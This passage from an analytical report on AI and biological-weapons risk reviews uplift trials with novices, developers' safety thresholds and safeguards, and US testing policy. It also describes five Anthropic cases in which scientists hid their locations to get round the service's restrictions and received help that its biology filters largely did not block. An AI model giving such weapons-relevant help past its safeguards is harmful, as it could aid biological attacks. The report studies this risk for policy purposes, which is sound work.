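Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that access helps at all. This analysis is more informative than the main comparison because it uses every success at every task, but they chose it only after the low completion rates had become clear, so it is weaker evidence than a result specified in advance.

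A ratio of 1.4 per task would multiply to about 2.7 over three independent tasks. That does not seem to have happened, as the same analysis estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A likely reason is that the tasks were not independent, since a person who is good at one tends to be good at the others.

People with models also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the group with models than in the group without. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into success, and an attacker would have no fixed deadline.

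The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, was one of the trial's three funders. It commented on the design but had no authority over it. Companies testing their own products is less of a concern here than with the planning exercises, because Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome measure before the trial began and settled their analysis before they knew which group each participant was in.

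### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory found slight evidence that AI models help novices with laboratory work (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory each spent about three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, while the other five had only the internet.

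On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, and one of the five without it did. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it. Chemical tests then confirmed the product for three people in the model group and two in the other.

These numbers are far too small to establish uplift. If four of the ten were going to finish on the first attempt with or without the model, chance alone would put at least three of them in the model group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, including people in the internet-only group, so the comparison was partly between the model and a human expert.

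Romero-Severson and colleagues think it is a mistake to seek statistical significance in trials like this, because people vary too much and the trials are too small. They would rather watch closely how people use a model and where it misleads them. In an early version of their experiment, close observation revealed that a model that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. But a government that wants to know how much a model adds to the risk still needs numbers, and Hong and colleagues showed that a trial with 153 people is possible.

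### Why the results differ

Tacit knowledge is many people's first explanation, and some of the evidence supports it. In Hong's trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if beginners mainly needed to watch someone do the work. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with model access became somewhat less confident in the models, while those without it became more convinced that a model would have helped.

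The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Growing cells is a classic example of a task that requires tacit knowledge, since beginners normally learn from somebody experienced how to keep cells clean and judge their health. Yet 55% of the internet-only group managed it, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected, and it was also the task with the clearest sign of help from models. The model group did slightly worse at DNA assembly, which involves more work on a screen, such as choosing the right pieces. Tacit knowledge probably explains part of the gap, but this trial supports the idea less than its headline result suggests.

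The trouble with DNA assembly often came from the models, which frequently gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but they were no quicker to submit a correct one. Ouagrham-Gormley predicted this problem for people who need a model's help.

In Zhang's experiment, novices often trusted models too little, and rejected or altered answers that were right. They were also overconfident. When participants with models reported being 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time. Novices lack the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one, so advising them to trust models more, or less, would not help them much. A wrong choice loses one question on a benchmark but can waste several days' work in a laboratory.

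Novices may also ask poor questions. Benchmarks give a model a precise problem in expert language, but a beginner may not know which details matter. In Hong's trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, though a photograph could have shown a model how the cells looked. However, the people who used the models most were not significantly better at growing cells. The four hours of training may have been too little, or asking better questions may require some knowledge of biology.

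Low statistical power explains why the main comparison is so inconclusive, but it probably does not explain the whole gap between Zhang's on-screen results and Hong's laboratory results. Zhang's odds ratio was 4.16. In Hong's trial, the odds ratio for growing cells, the task with the most successes to compare, works out to about 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit is about 3.5. The two studies' intervals overlap, so the comparison is not decisive, but a laboratory effect as large as the on-screen one would probably have shown up.

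Both studies used models from mid-2025, so the models' age cannot explain the disagreement. Their age does matter for anyone applying the laboratory results today. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to a METR post by a member of the trial's team. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up, so a company that plans to release a model within weeks of training it cannot wait for such a trial. The post proposes running these trials about twice a year and using them to check what the benchmarks mean.

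### The case that the trials understate the risk

The trials could understate how much models can help a determined person. An attacker might spend months learning to use a model well, or use software that others have built around it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trials could also overstate an attacker's chances. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to hide their work. They practised separate tasks without having to combine them into one project. Because both groups had these advantages, it is hard to say whether the trial overstated or understated the difference that models make, and METR's post leaves the question open.

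Some specialists think the need for tacit knowledge does little to protect the public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis arguing that people overstate this barrier and that studies of novices therefore understate the risk. The analysis also reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus that infects humans.

If that is right, the models' knowledge is no longer the main limit, at least for that task. But the user must still carry out the guidance. Most participants in Hong's trial failed to assemble the DNA, even though their models scored well on virology questions.

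This argument is compatible with RAND's null result of 2024, which came from a small study of older models and doesn't rule out a higher risk from later ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites one source that found no support in the literature for a significant increase in risk from public language models, and another that found recent models can give motivated people significant guidance. Both findings could likewise be true, because what models can explain is a separate question from how much they add to the risk.

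An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called the evidence on AI and biological weapons "limited and contested". Hong's trial, published four months later, added to that evidence. METR says the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. A modest reduction seems right, because the trial found less uplift than they had predicted but could not rule out a moderate amount.

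### People who already have training

Perhaps the most serious objection to these trials is that they studied novices rather than trained biologists. A novice fails at so many points that help with a few of them may change nothing, whereas a trained biologist might need help with only one. Trained biologists can also ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, both of which novices in the trials found difficult.

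*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* divides the possible gains from AI by level of training. People with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, while specialists are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting. States and other well-funded groups may gain least in relative terms, but even a small improvement in their abilities could matter more.

Relative uplift is a poor guide to which group matters most. In a hypothetical example, a model triples a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% and raises a trained person's chance from 20% to 30%. The trained person gains 10 percentage points and the novice only 0.2, so 50 novices would have to attempt an attack to add as many expected successes as one trained person. A government would also need to know how many people in each group might try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

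Neither of the two larger studies can settle whether the benefit of using models depends on a person's experience in biology. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how much models helped more and less experienced people grow cells, but they had recruited only novices, so the range of experience was narrow. Zhang and colleagues had scores for experts working without models but not with them.

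The controlled comparisons with trained biologists described earlier, by OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026, scored written work. The evidence from laboratory work consists more of demonstrations. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that junior researchers have carried out successful gene-editing experiments with the help of CRISPR-GPT, an AI system built for that purpose. This shows that a model can be useful to people with some training, but because there was no comparison group, it does not show how much they would have achieved on their own.

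In a February 2026 post, METR wrote that researchers still needed to start piloting trials with teams of experts. Experts are harder to recruit than students. Success is also harder to define in original research, because there is no established procedure to compare the results with, and work closer to real weapons requires stricter oversight. These are good reasons to have started with novices, but they mean that experts, who are the people most able to act on a model's advice, are the group with the least published laboratory evidence.

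Laboratory robots can replace some of the manual skill that novices lack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, and the robot assembled DNA with the intended sequence. For now, though, most people with access to such robots already work in well-equipped laboratories, so trained people are likely to benefit first.

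## Developers' safety thresholds and recorded misuse

AI companies release new models too often to wait for a year-long laboratory trial of each one, so they use quicker tests to decide how much protection a model needs. Since 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI have released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. Those safeguards do not prove that the models are dangerous. Other evidence comes from what people do with a model after its release. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. Outsiders depend mostly on what the companies choose to publish about both the tests and the use of their models.

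### What a threshold triggers

Companies write safety thresholds in advance. Each one describes a capability and the protections the company commits to if a model has it.

Anthropic grouped its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels. Before May 2025, it had released every model at level 2, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its parameters against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 added defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. The company's policy at the time required level 3 if a model had reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below it.

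Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at level 3 that month as a precaution. The model's result in the planning trial with novices was only slightly below the company's limit, and Anthropic could not rule out the kind of help that level 3 is meant to prevent, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). The company wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the stronger protections. It might remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

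The new safeguards included narrow automatic filters, which checked what users asked and what the model answered and blocked extended help with CBRN weapons. Anthropic did not design them to hide single facts that anyone can look up. It also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had been preparing for future models that were increasingly likely to meet the threshold, and wanted the safeguards working before it needed them.

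### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code for its user. The company's "High" level is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the product as High, although it said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

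Its stated reason was that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model across without any one test showing it. This is a sensible worry, because a company that demanded clear proof at every step could pass the threshold without ever getting that proof.

The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on one set of virology questions, and it scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists on questions about faulty laboratory protocols. SecureBio, an outside tester, found a clearer improvement on very hard questions that required searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four out of ten correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's older o3 model.

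SecureBio had chosen those ten questions because o3 usually got them wrong and they suited a model good at searching. If ChatGPT agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance of getting each question right, it would still have answered at least four correctly about 5% of the time. The improvement was probably real, but ten questions are too few to measure how large it was.

OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. The specialists thought graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would gain most, because they already had laboratory experience and judgement. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months and cost thousands of dollars, so they thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice. This did not measure uplift, because the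 specialists were estimating what other people would manage.

NTI's *Risky Business* praised the rating because OpenAI had acted without waiting for definitive evidence. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent* is more critical of OpenAI's security standard, which it describes as so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

Press coverage was less careful with the distinction. Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that the model could "potentially" help novices create biological threats, but the headline, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, left out "potentially".

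OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording for GPT-5, and in August 2026 OpenAI was still treating its new models as High in biology.

### Known weapons and novel ones

In 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers weapons that people already know how to make. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The notes give the example of an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so this group could include a programmer who has never worked in a laboratory, but not people without a technical background.

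Anthropic has changed the definition of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. An earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The newer version concerns whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

Anthropic called the change a clarification. But the new threshold, as described, looks harder to reach, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace the team's best members. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed the model below CB-2.

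Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September 2026. In a model report dated 2 October, Anthropic (2026) treats it as having CB-1 capabilities and finds that it does not reach CB-2. It nevertheless has broader safeguards than Claude Opus 5, a July model with the same rating. The additional restrictions limit some biology research that could be used for good as well as harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which has the same rating but is weaker at the skills needed for novel weapons, kept the narrower safeguards.

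Anthropic can also apply different safeguards to the same model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1, the general-use configuration, has additional restrictions on biology.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has shown"

A company may add safeguards because it has evidence of uplift that shows a danger exists, or because its evidence of safety is too weak to rule the danger out. Both findings can lead to the same safeguards, so the safeguards alone do not indicate which one the company made.

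A company's cautious decision to add safeguards can reveal little about how dangerous its model is. Suppose a company thinks that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 50 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. It should then add safeguards whenever it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Someone who knows only that the company added safeguards can infer only that its estimate was above 2%. If the possible disaster were worse, the threshold would be lower and the decision would reveal even less about the model.

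Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same protections against chemical and biological weapons misuse as Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic considered Sonnet 5's uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop these weapons "limited", though it was uncertain about this. It treats Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1 based on automated tests, without trials with human participants, because the model is not among its most capable.

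A model's rating can also rise because a test has stopped working, as biology benchmarks did once models beat experts on most of them. A company may then have to add safeguards even though nobody has shown that the model helps a person in a laboratory. Anthropic later described adding safeguards in May 2025 as "a precautionary decision" and linked it to improving test results.

None of this makes the decisions wrong. Safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary waste some money and inconvenience some biologists, but those harms are small compared with an epidemic that might happen without safeguards.

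In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" CB-1, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the assessment. This is stronger evidence than a statement that the company could not rule out the danger. Anthropic reached this conclusion within the two to three years that Amodei had named in 2023, so it somewhat supports his forecast.

Anthropic's judgement that its model "likely crossed" the CB-1 threshold would be stronger evidence if it rested on a trial with beginners. Anthropic based it partly on the model's ability to save even experts substantial time, but CB-1 concerns people with much less training. In Anthropic's virology trial, even trained biologists using Mythos Preview still made critical errors. "Likely crossed" is better evidence of uplift than "not yet determined", but Anthropic was judging its own model and, in effect, its own chief executive's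 prediction.

### Five cases from Anthropic's records

When Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* on 10 September 2026, it made the point that tests of what a model can do cannot show that anyone would use it to develop a weapon. The document covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, mostly cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and propaganda. One part describes five biological cases. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

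The people involved were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they had hidden their locations. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries.

| Research | Institutional link | What Claude did | Did the biology filters block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Planned for a military research institute | Later edited research documents | Blocked the grant application |
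| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A credible institution | Helped with data analysis, study design and editing | Kept the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | State-associated laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | No |
| Catalogue of animal venoms, used to design new compounds | State-supported programme | Helped build the catalogue and the design software | Largely not |
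| Computer redesign of toxins | National research programme | Helped with the research and its progress reports | Largely not |

Anthropic considers the chikungunya case one of the more worrying ones because of the proposed experiments and their location. The application presented the scientists as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The filters blocked every exchange about the application. However, the operators of the service the researchers relied on returned within days of the first bans, and the research continued.

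In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the model gave limited, mostly clerical help, and believes the project was at a very early stage. But the company saw signs that the research group probably had physical access to the viruses.

The other three cases are harder to classify. The orthopoxvirus project focused on weakening a virus, a normal aim in vaccine research, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The venom project had an explicit medical purpose, including new painkillers, but its catalogue also covered compounds that paralyse. In the toxin project, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. This can hide a weapons programme, but scientists also hide unpublished work from competitors.

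Anthropic writes of all these scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

Concealing a location is weak evidence of bad intent, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to do it to use Claude for anything, including cancer research. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts by users who had got around its restrictions. Most of these efforts were ordinary civilian science.

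Scientists who mean no harm can contribute to a weapon without knowing it. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

Anthropic also argues that sophisticated actors will make their requests look innocent, and that openly malicious requests usually come from amateurs. This is plausible, and it means an innocent-looking request could come from either a medical project or a weapons project. Anthropic concludes that filters are not enough and that companies need to know who their users are and where they work.

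### How the cases became headlines

Some outlets kept Anthropic's caution by including the word "possible" in their headlines. CBS News titled its story *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, and The New York Times used *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The New York Times also reported that Anthropic had withheld names partly because it was uncertain about the scientists' aims.

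Other reports presented possible support for weapons as weapons research, including TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) and Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quoted Anthropic's careful wording, but the headline omitted it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* opens by describing researchers using the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic did not claim.

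Anthropic describes state funding or state institutions in most of the cases. But governments fund a large share of the world's biology research, so public funding does not by itself show that a project is part of a weapons programme.

The word "blocked" is also misleading, because Claude finished the orthopoxvirus application and the two toxin projects went largely unhindered until Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic says this was intended, because it built the filters to keep novices away from known weapons.

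Even the sober CBS News story misapplied a caveat from Anthropic. Anthropic had said of evaluations that evidence of capability cannot demonstrate real-world use, and it presented the five cases as a way to fill that gap. CBS News applied the caveat to the cases themselves.

### Where the unskilled terrorist went

The people in the five cases were all professional scientists. Several had state support, and at least some had access to laboratories that a beginner lacks. They mostly wanted help with tasks such as writing, data and planning, as other scientists do. The warnings of 2023 had instead encouraged officials to imagine an untrained person learning to make a weapon from a chatbot.

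This fits the view that trained people have more to gain from models than novices do, and it also fits Amodei's testimony, which left open who would gain. But the scientists already had their training and institutions before they used Claude. The model seems to have saved them time, and Anthropic does not describe it giving any of them an ability they lacked.

The cases also don't measure how much time the model saved. Drafting a grant application in an hour is fast, but it doesn't show that the model would speed up the research itself. The cases include no comparison with similar scientists who had no model, so Anthropic's estimates of uplift have the same weakness as the expert judgements of 2023.

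The five cases are also a poor guide to who is trying to misuse Claude, because Anthropic picked them as illustrations in a document about its most notable and novel discoveries. The filters are supposed to stop beginners early, and a beginner who gave up after Claude refused a first, clumsy question would be unlikely to appear in such a document.

In Anthropic's view, the cases show that states of concern are connected with significant dual-use research, and that researchers in those states regularly get around its controls. It took them as evidence "not of the imminence" of biological threats that Claude was making worse. Its claim is much narrower than the one in the headlines, and the cases support it reasonably well if Anthropic has described them accurately.

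Readers have little way to check whether it has. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities and other AI companies, but without names and places nobody else can examine the research. It says that identifying the scientists could expose them to harm, which is a fair reason, since it isn't accusing them of anything. The company also had a commercial interest in its public image. A story carried by WDBO noted that it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Publishing the cases could make Anthropic look vigilant, but the cases also showed its product helping with research it considered dangerous.

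### What the public record lacks

None of the trials, ratings or misuse cases described so far involves a biological attack that AI made possible, or documents a beginner getting far enough with a model's help to become dangerous. Anthropic reports no finished biological weapon, and no attempt to release one, in any of its five cases.

This offers little reassurance because fatal bioterrorism attacks are rare. The count of incidents from 1972 to 2014 includes only one, a rate of roughly one every 40 years. If AI had doubled that rate in 2023, there would still be about a 93% chance that the increase would have caused no fatal attacks in the following three years. If AI had multiplied the rate by ten, that chance would be about 51%.

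Three years is probably too generous as well. Anthropic first judged in April 2026 that one of its models had likely crossed CB-1, and the Soviet staff at Stepnogorsk needed years to turn complete instructions into a weapon. A project that began with the help of a 2026 model might not have had its first serious failure yet.

Secrecy limits what is known about misuse. A group that fails in private has no reason to announce it, and police who catch a group may not learn which software it used. Anthropic can search its own records, but not those of a group running an open-weight model privately. The absence of attacks is evidence against any claim that AI has already made them common, but it reveals very little about whether AI has made them somewhat more likely.

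## Security agencies as testers and users of AI

Unlike most outsiders, a government can ask AI companies to let it test their models. The Biden administration set up a body to do this in 2023 and, a year later, gave some of the weapons testing to the security agencies. Those agencies also wanted to use the models in their own intelligence work, cyber operations and warfare. By June 2026, President Trump was ordering them to adopt frontier models quickly. The public text of the document containing that order does not mention biological weapons.

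### Two jobs in one memorandum

On 24 October 2024, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, gave detailed instructions to the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. The institute was to be AI companies' main contact in government and lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release. Within 180 days it was to test at least two models to see whether they could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, or act maliciously on their own.

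Biden gave the classified tests to other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, would test how well models could assist cyberattacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would test them for nuclear and radiological risks, both as supplied and after modifications that could make them more capable. Each agency had 120 days to develop the ability to run these tests. Classified testing for biological risks was well behind, even though biology had dominated the warnings of 2023. For biological and chemical weapons, Biden asked only for a roadmap for classified tests within 210 days and a pilot project within 270.

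Part of the difficulty was diplomatic. The roadmap had to include ways to ensure that nobody "misconstrued" the tests as work on offensive weapons. If an agency asks a model how to make a biological weapon and then checks whether the answer would work, another country could mistake this for weapons development, which the Biological Weapons Convention forbids. The problem hardly arises with nuclear weapons, because the United States openly has them.

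Trump took office 88 days after Biden signed the memorandum, before any of these deadlines. NSM-25 is therefore good evidence of what the Biden administration wanted, but not of what the agencies later did.

The other half of the White House memorandum was about using AI. Biden told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to buy and approve AI systems faster, and to make it easier for companies that had never worked for the government to compete. He warned that the country risked losing ground to "strategic competitors" if it moved too slowly. He also ordered a framework that would ban some uses and set minimum safeguards, including human oversight, for others that could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

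Biden gave the two kinds of evaluation to different bodies. The civilian AI Safety Institute would examine how other people, such as terrorists, might misuse a model. An agency that wanted to use the same model for national-security work would decide for itself whether the model was suitable, subject to the framework. Biden did not assign the institute to examine how agencies such as the Pentagon might use a model.

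### The complaint about neglected military uses

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, object to this imbalance in policy. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and Whittaker works at Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Writing in the same month as NSM-25, they argued that the debate about dual-use AI had fixated on hypothetical CBRN weapons, which obscured what armed forces were already doing with AI.

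Their main concern is the use of AI to find, watch and select targets. Their examples include three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which used personal data to do this and which they link to a large civilian death toll in Gaza. They acknowledge that these were not general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. But companies were offering such models for similar jobs. The defence contractor Primer, for example, advertised software that automatically wrote targeting reports from public sources.

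Worry about CBRN weapons led policymakers to set thresholds for computing power and to propose restricting open-weight models. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that neither measure applies to a smaller model that helps an army choose targets, and they point out that almost no model exceeded the thresholds when they wrote. They add that neither measure removes personal data from the material companies use to train models. An enemy might recover some of that data by questioning a model and use it to identify and track people. Commercial models also bring new weaknesses into military systems, because an attacker could plant harmful examples in the public web pages used to train them. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that governments may have to keep commercial models away from military systems and personal data altogether.

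They are right that a threshold designed around weapons of mass destruction misses most military uses. Their claim that warnings about biological weapons drew scrutiny away from military AI is harder to accept, because they don't measure how much scrutiny it received or would have received without those warnings. Biden's executive order of October 2023 said little about military uses partly because it left them to a separate memorandum, which became NSM-25. That memorandum covered military uses at length, though it did little about personal data in commercial models beyond directing agencies to review the issue.

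Critics could fairly call the biological danger "hypothetical" in October 2024, when the controlled studies had found no statistically significant uplift from AI. But a biological attack that caused an epidemic could kill far more people than any targeting system has, so the lack of evidence does not settle which danger deserved more attention. A government can also examine both. The critics are still right that the Biden administration arranged outside testing for biological risks but left the security agencies largely to assess their own use of AI.

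### What classified knowledge adds

The usual argument for having security agencies test AI models for weapons knowledge is that only they have the secrets needed to run the tests. That argument is very strong for nuclear weapons, because US law keeps much of the information about their design secret as "restricted data". A company without access to that information could not write realistic test questions or tell whether a model had answered them correctly. NSM-25 specifically allowed the NNSA to use restricted data in its tests.

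The case for testing by security agencies is weaker in biology. SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific wrote demanding tests without working inside a security agency, and much of the relevant science is published. Biden assigned the unclassified biological tests to a civilian institute. Steph Guerra, a biologist, said in an October podcast (RAND, 2026) that while at NIST she had built up the government's ability to test models for national-security risks.

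Security agencies can still contribute important knowledge about the attackers. Uplift depends on what a particular group already knows and what is holding it back, and intelligence about real groups is mostly secret. An outside tester can find out whether a model corrects a certain laboratory mistake, but may not know whether any hostile group is making that mistake. NSM-25 directed the Department of Homeland Security to supply threat information for the biological tests and help interpret the results.

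None of this rebuts Khlaaf and colleagues' argument about military uses, which does not concern which agency should test models for nuclear secrets. The NNSA could do that testing without any other agency adopting the models for targeting. The need for classified knowledge justifies giving security agencies a role in testing, but it does not affect how fast the Pentagon should buy AI.

Acting as both tester and user of AI also gives a security agency a conflict of interest. An agency that discovers a model is unusually good at breaking into computers has reason both to warn the public and to want the model for itself. The conflict is smaller for biological weapons, which the United States has renounced, than for cyber operations, which the NSA carries out.

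### From safety to standards

On 3 June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long.

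Lutnick kept the weapons tests under the new name. He told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks. The US Department of Commerce said CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Calling biosecurity risks demonstrable somewhat overstated the evidence at the time, which came mostly from written plans and test questions.

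People disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw priorities shifting away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

MacKenzie seems closer to the truth about biology. NSM-25 had listed cyber, biological and chemical risks and the danger of models acting on their own, and had called for tests of discrimination, privacy and other rights where appropriate. Lutnick listed only the cyber, biological and chemical risks. Carvao's description better fits CAISI's new duties, which included assessing foreign AI systems, resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and securing American dominance of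 international standards. When the new administration narrowed the idea of AI safety, it mainly kept the dangers that officials could describe as security threats, including biological weapons. The House Science Committee (2026) still listed biosecurity evaluations among CAISI's tasks in a briefing paper for a January hearing.

### Biology in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by a Washington think tank, quotes the plan's opening, which describes a race for "global dominance" in AI that will bring the winner economic and military benefits. The plan also warns, in terms much like the warnings of 2023, that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" (Bullock, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, 2025).

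The AI Action Plan's section on biosecurity calls for enforceable DNA screening for researchers with federal funding. It also calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models together with agencies that understand biological risks, and to keep those evaluations up to date with the help of security agencies and research institutions. Several of these measures had been among the main recommendations of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, according to its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. Biosecurity specialists therefore got much of what they wanted from an administration hostile to AI regulation, though this doesn't prove that the centre persuaded anyone.

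Hopkins worried that CAISI would take on too much. AI companies were already running large numbers of biological tests, and she thought the government lacked the resources to duplicate them. She wanted CAISI to start with the outcomes she considered most important, namely pandemics, then identify the abilities that could lead to them and test only for those.

She also wanted CAISI to look beyond chatbots. Her example was Evo 2, a biological model released in February 2025 and trained with about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than 22 times the reporting threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order, but Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, so nobody had to report Evo 2. Jassi Pannu, a colleague of Hopkins, had nevertheless provided a safety evaluation of the model.

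The plan promotes biological AI as well as guarding against its misuse. It proposes exploring sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land, partly to provide training data for future biological models. Hopkins thought this could speed up drug discovery but recommended exceptions or secure storage for data on germs that might cause a pandemic.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The government's next step on testing dealt with computer security. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

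Trump's order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence or approval for new models.

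The order does not mention biological weapons or CBRN. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency run the process, and NIST is only consulted. Trump did not name the health department or the Department of Energy, though he left room for "other agencies". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the aims as better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and continued leadership in AI.

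The biosecurity newsletter by mattsbiodefense calls the review voluntary, classified and "squarely cyber-focused", and says biology is conspicuously missing. It is right about the subject matter but slightly wrong about the procedure. It places the 30 days before public release, but the order counts them from the release to trusted partners, who are supposed to get a model early. Under the order, the classified part is the process for measuring models' cyber skills.

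A developer could still take a new model to CAISI for biological tests, because Trump did not withdraw the task Lutnick had given it. But Trump had created a special process for cyber risk, with a deadline, a designated decision-maker and the attention of senior officials, and he did not create an equivalent for biology.

It is reasonable to treat cyber and biological risks differently. AI-assisted cyberattacks were already happening and appear in Anthropic's misuse records for 2026, while the evidence on biological uplift was still in dispute. Defenders can also use early access to a model to find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers get the same tool, but thirty days is far too short to develop a vaccine. These differences do not explain leaving biology out completely, because officials could still use early access to learn whether a model needed stronger biological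 safeguards before many people used it.

### NSPM-11

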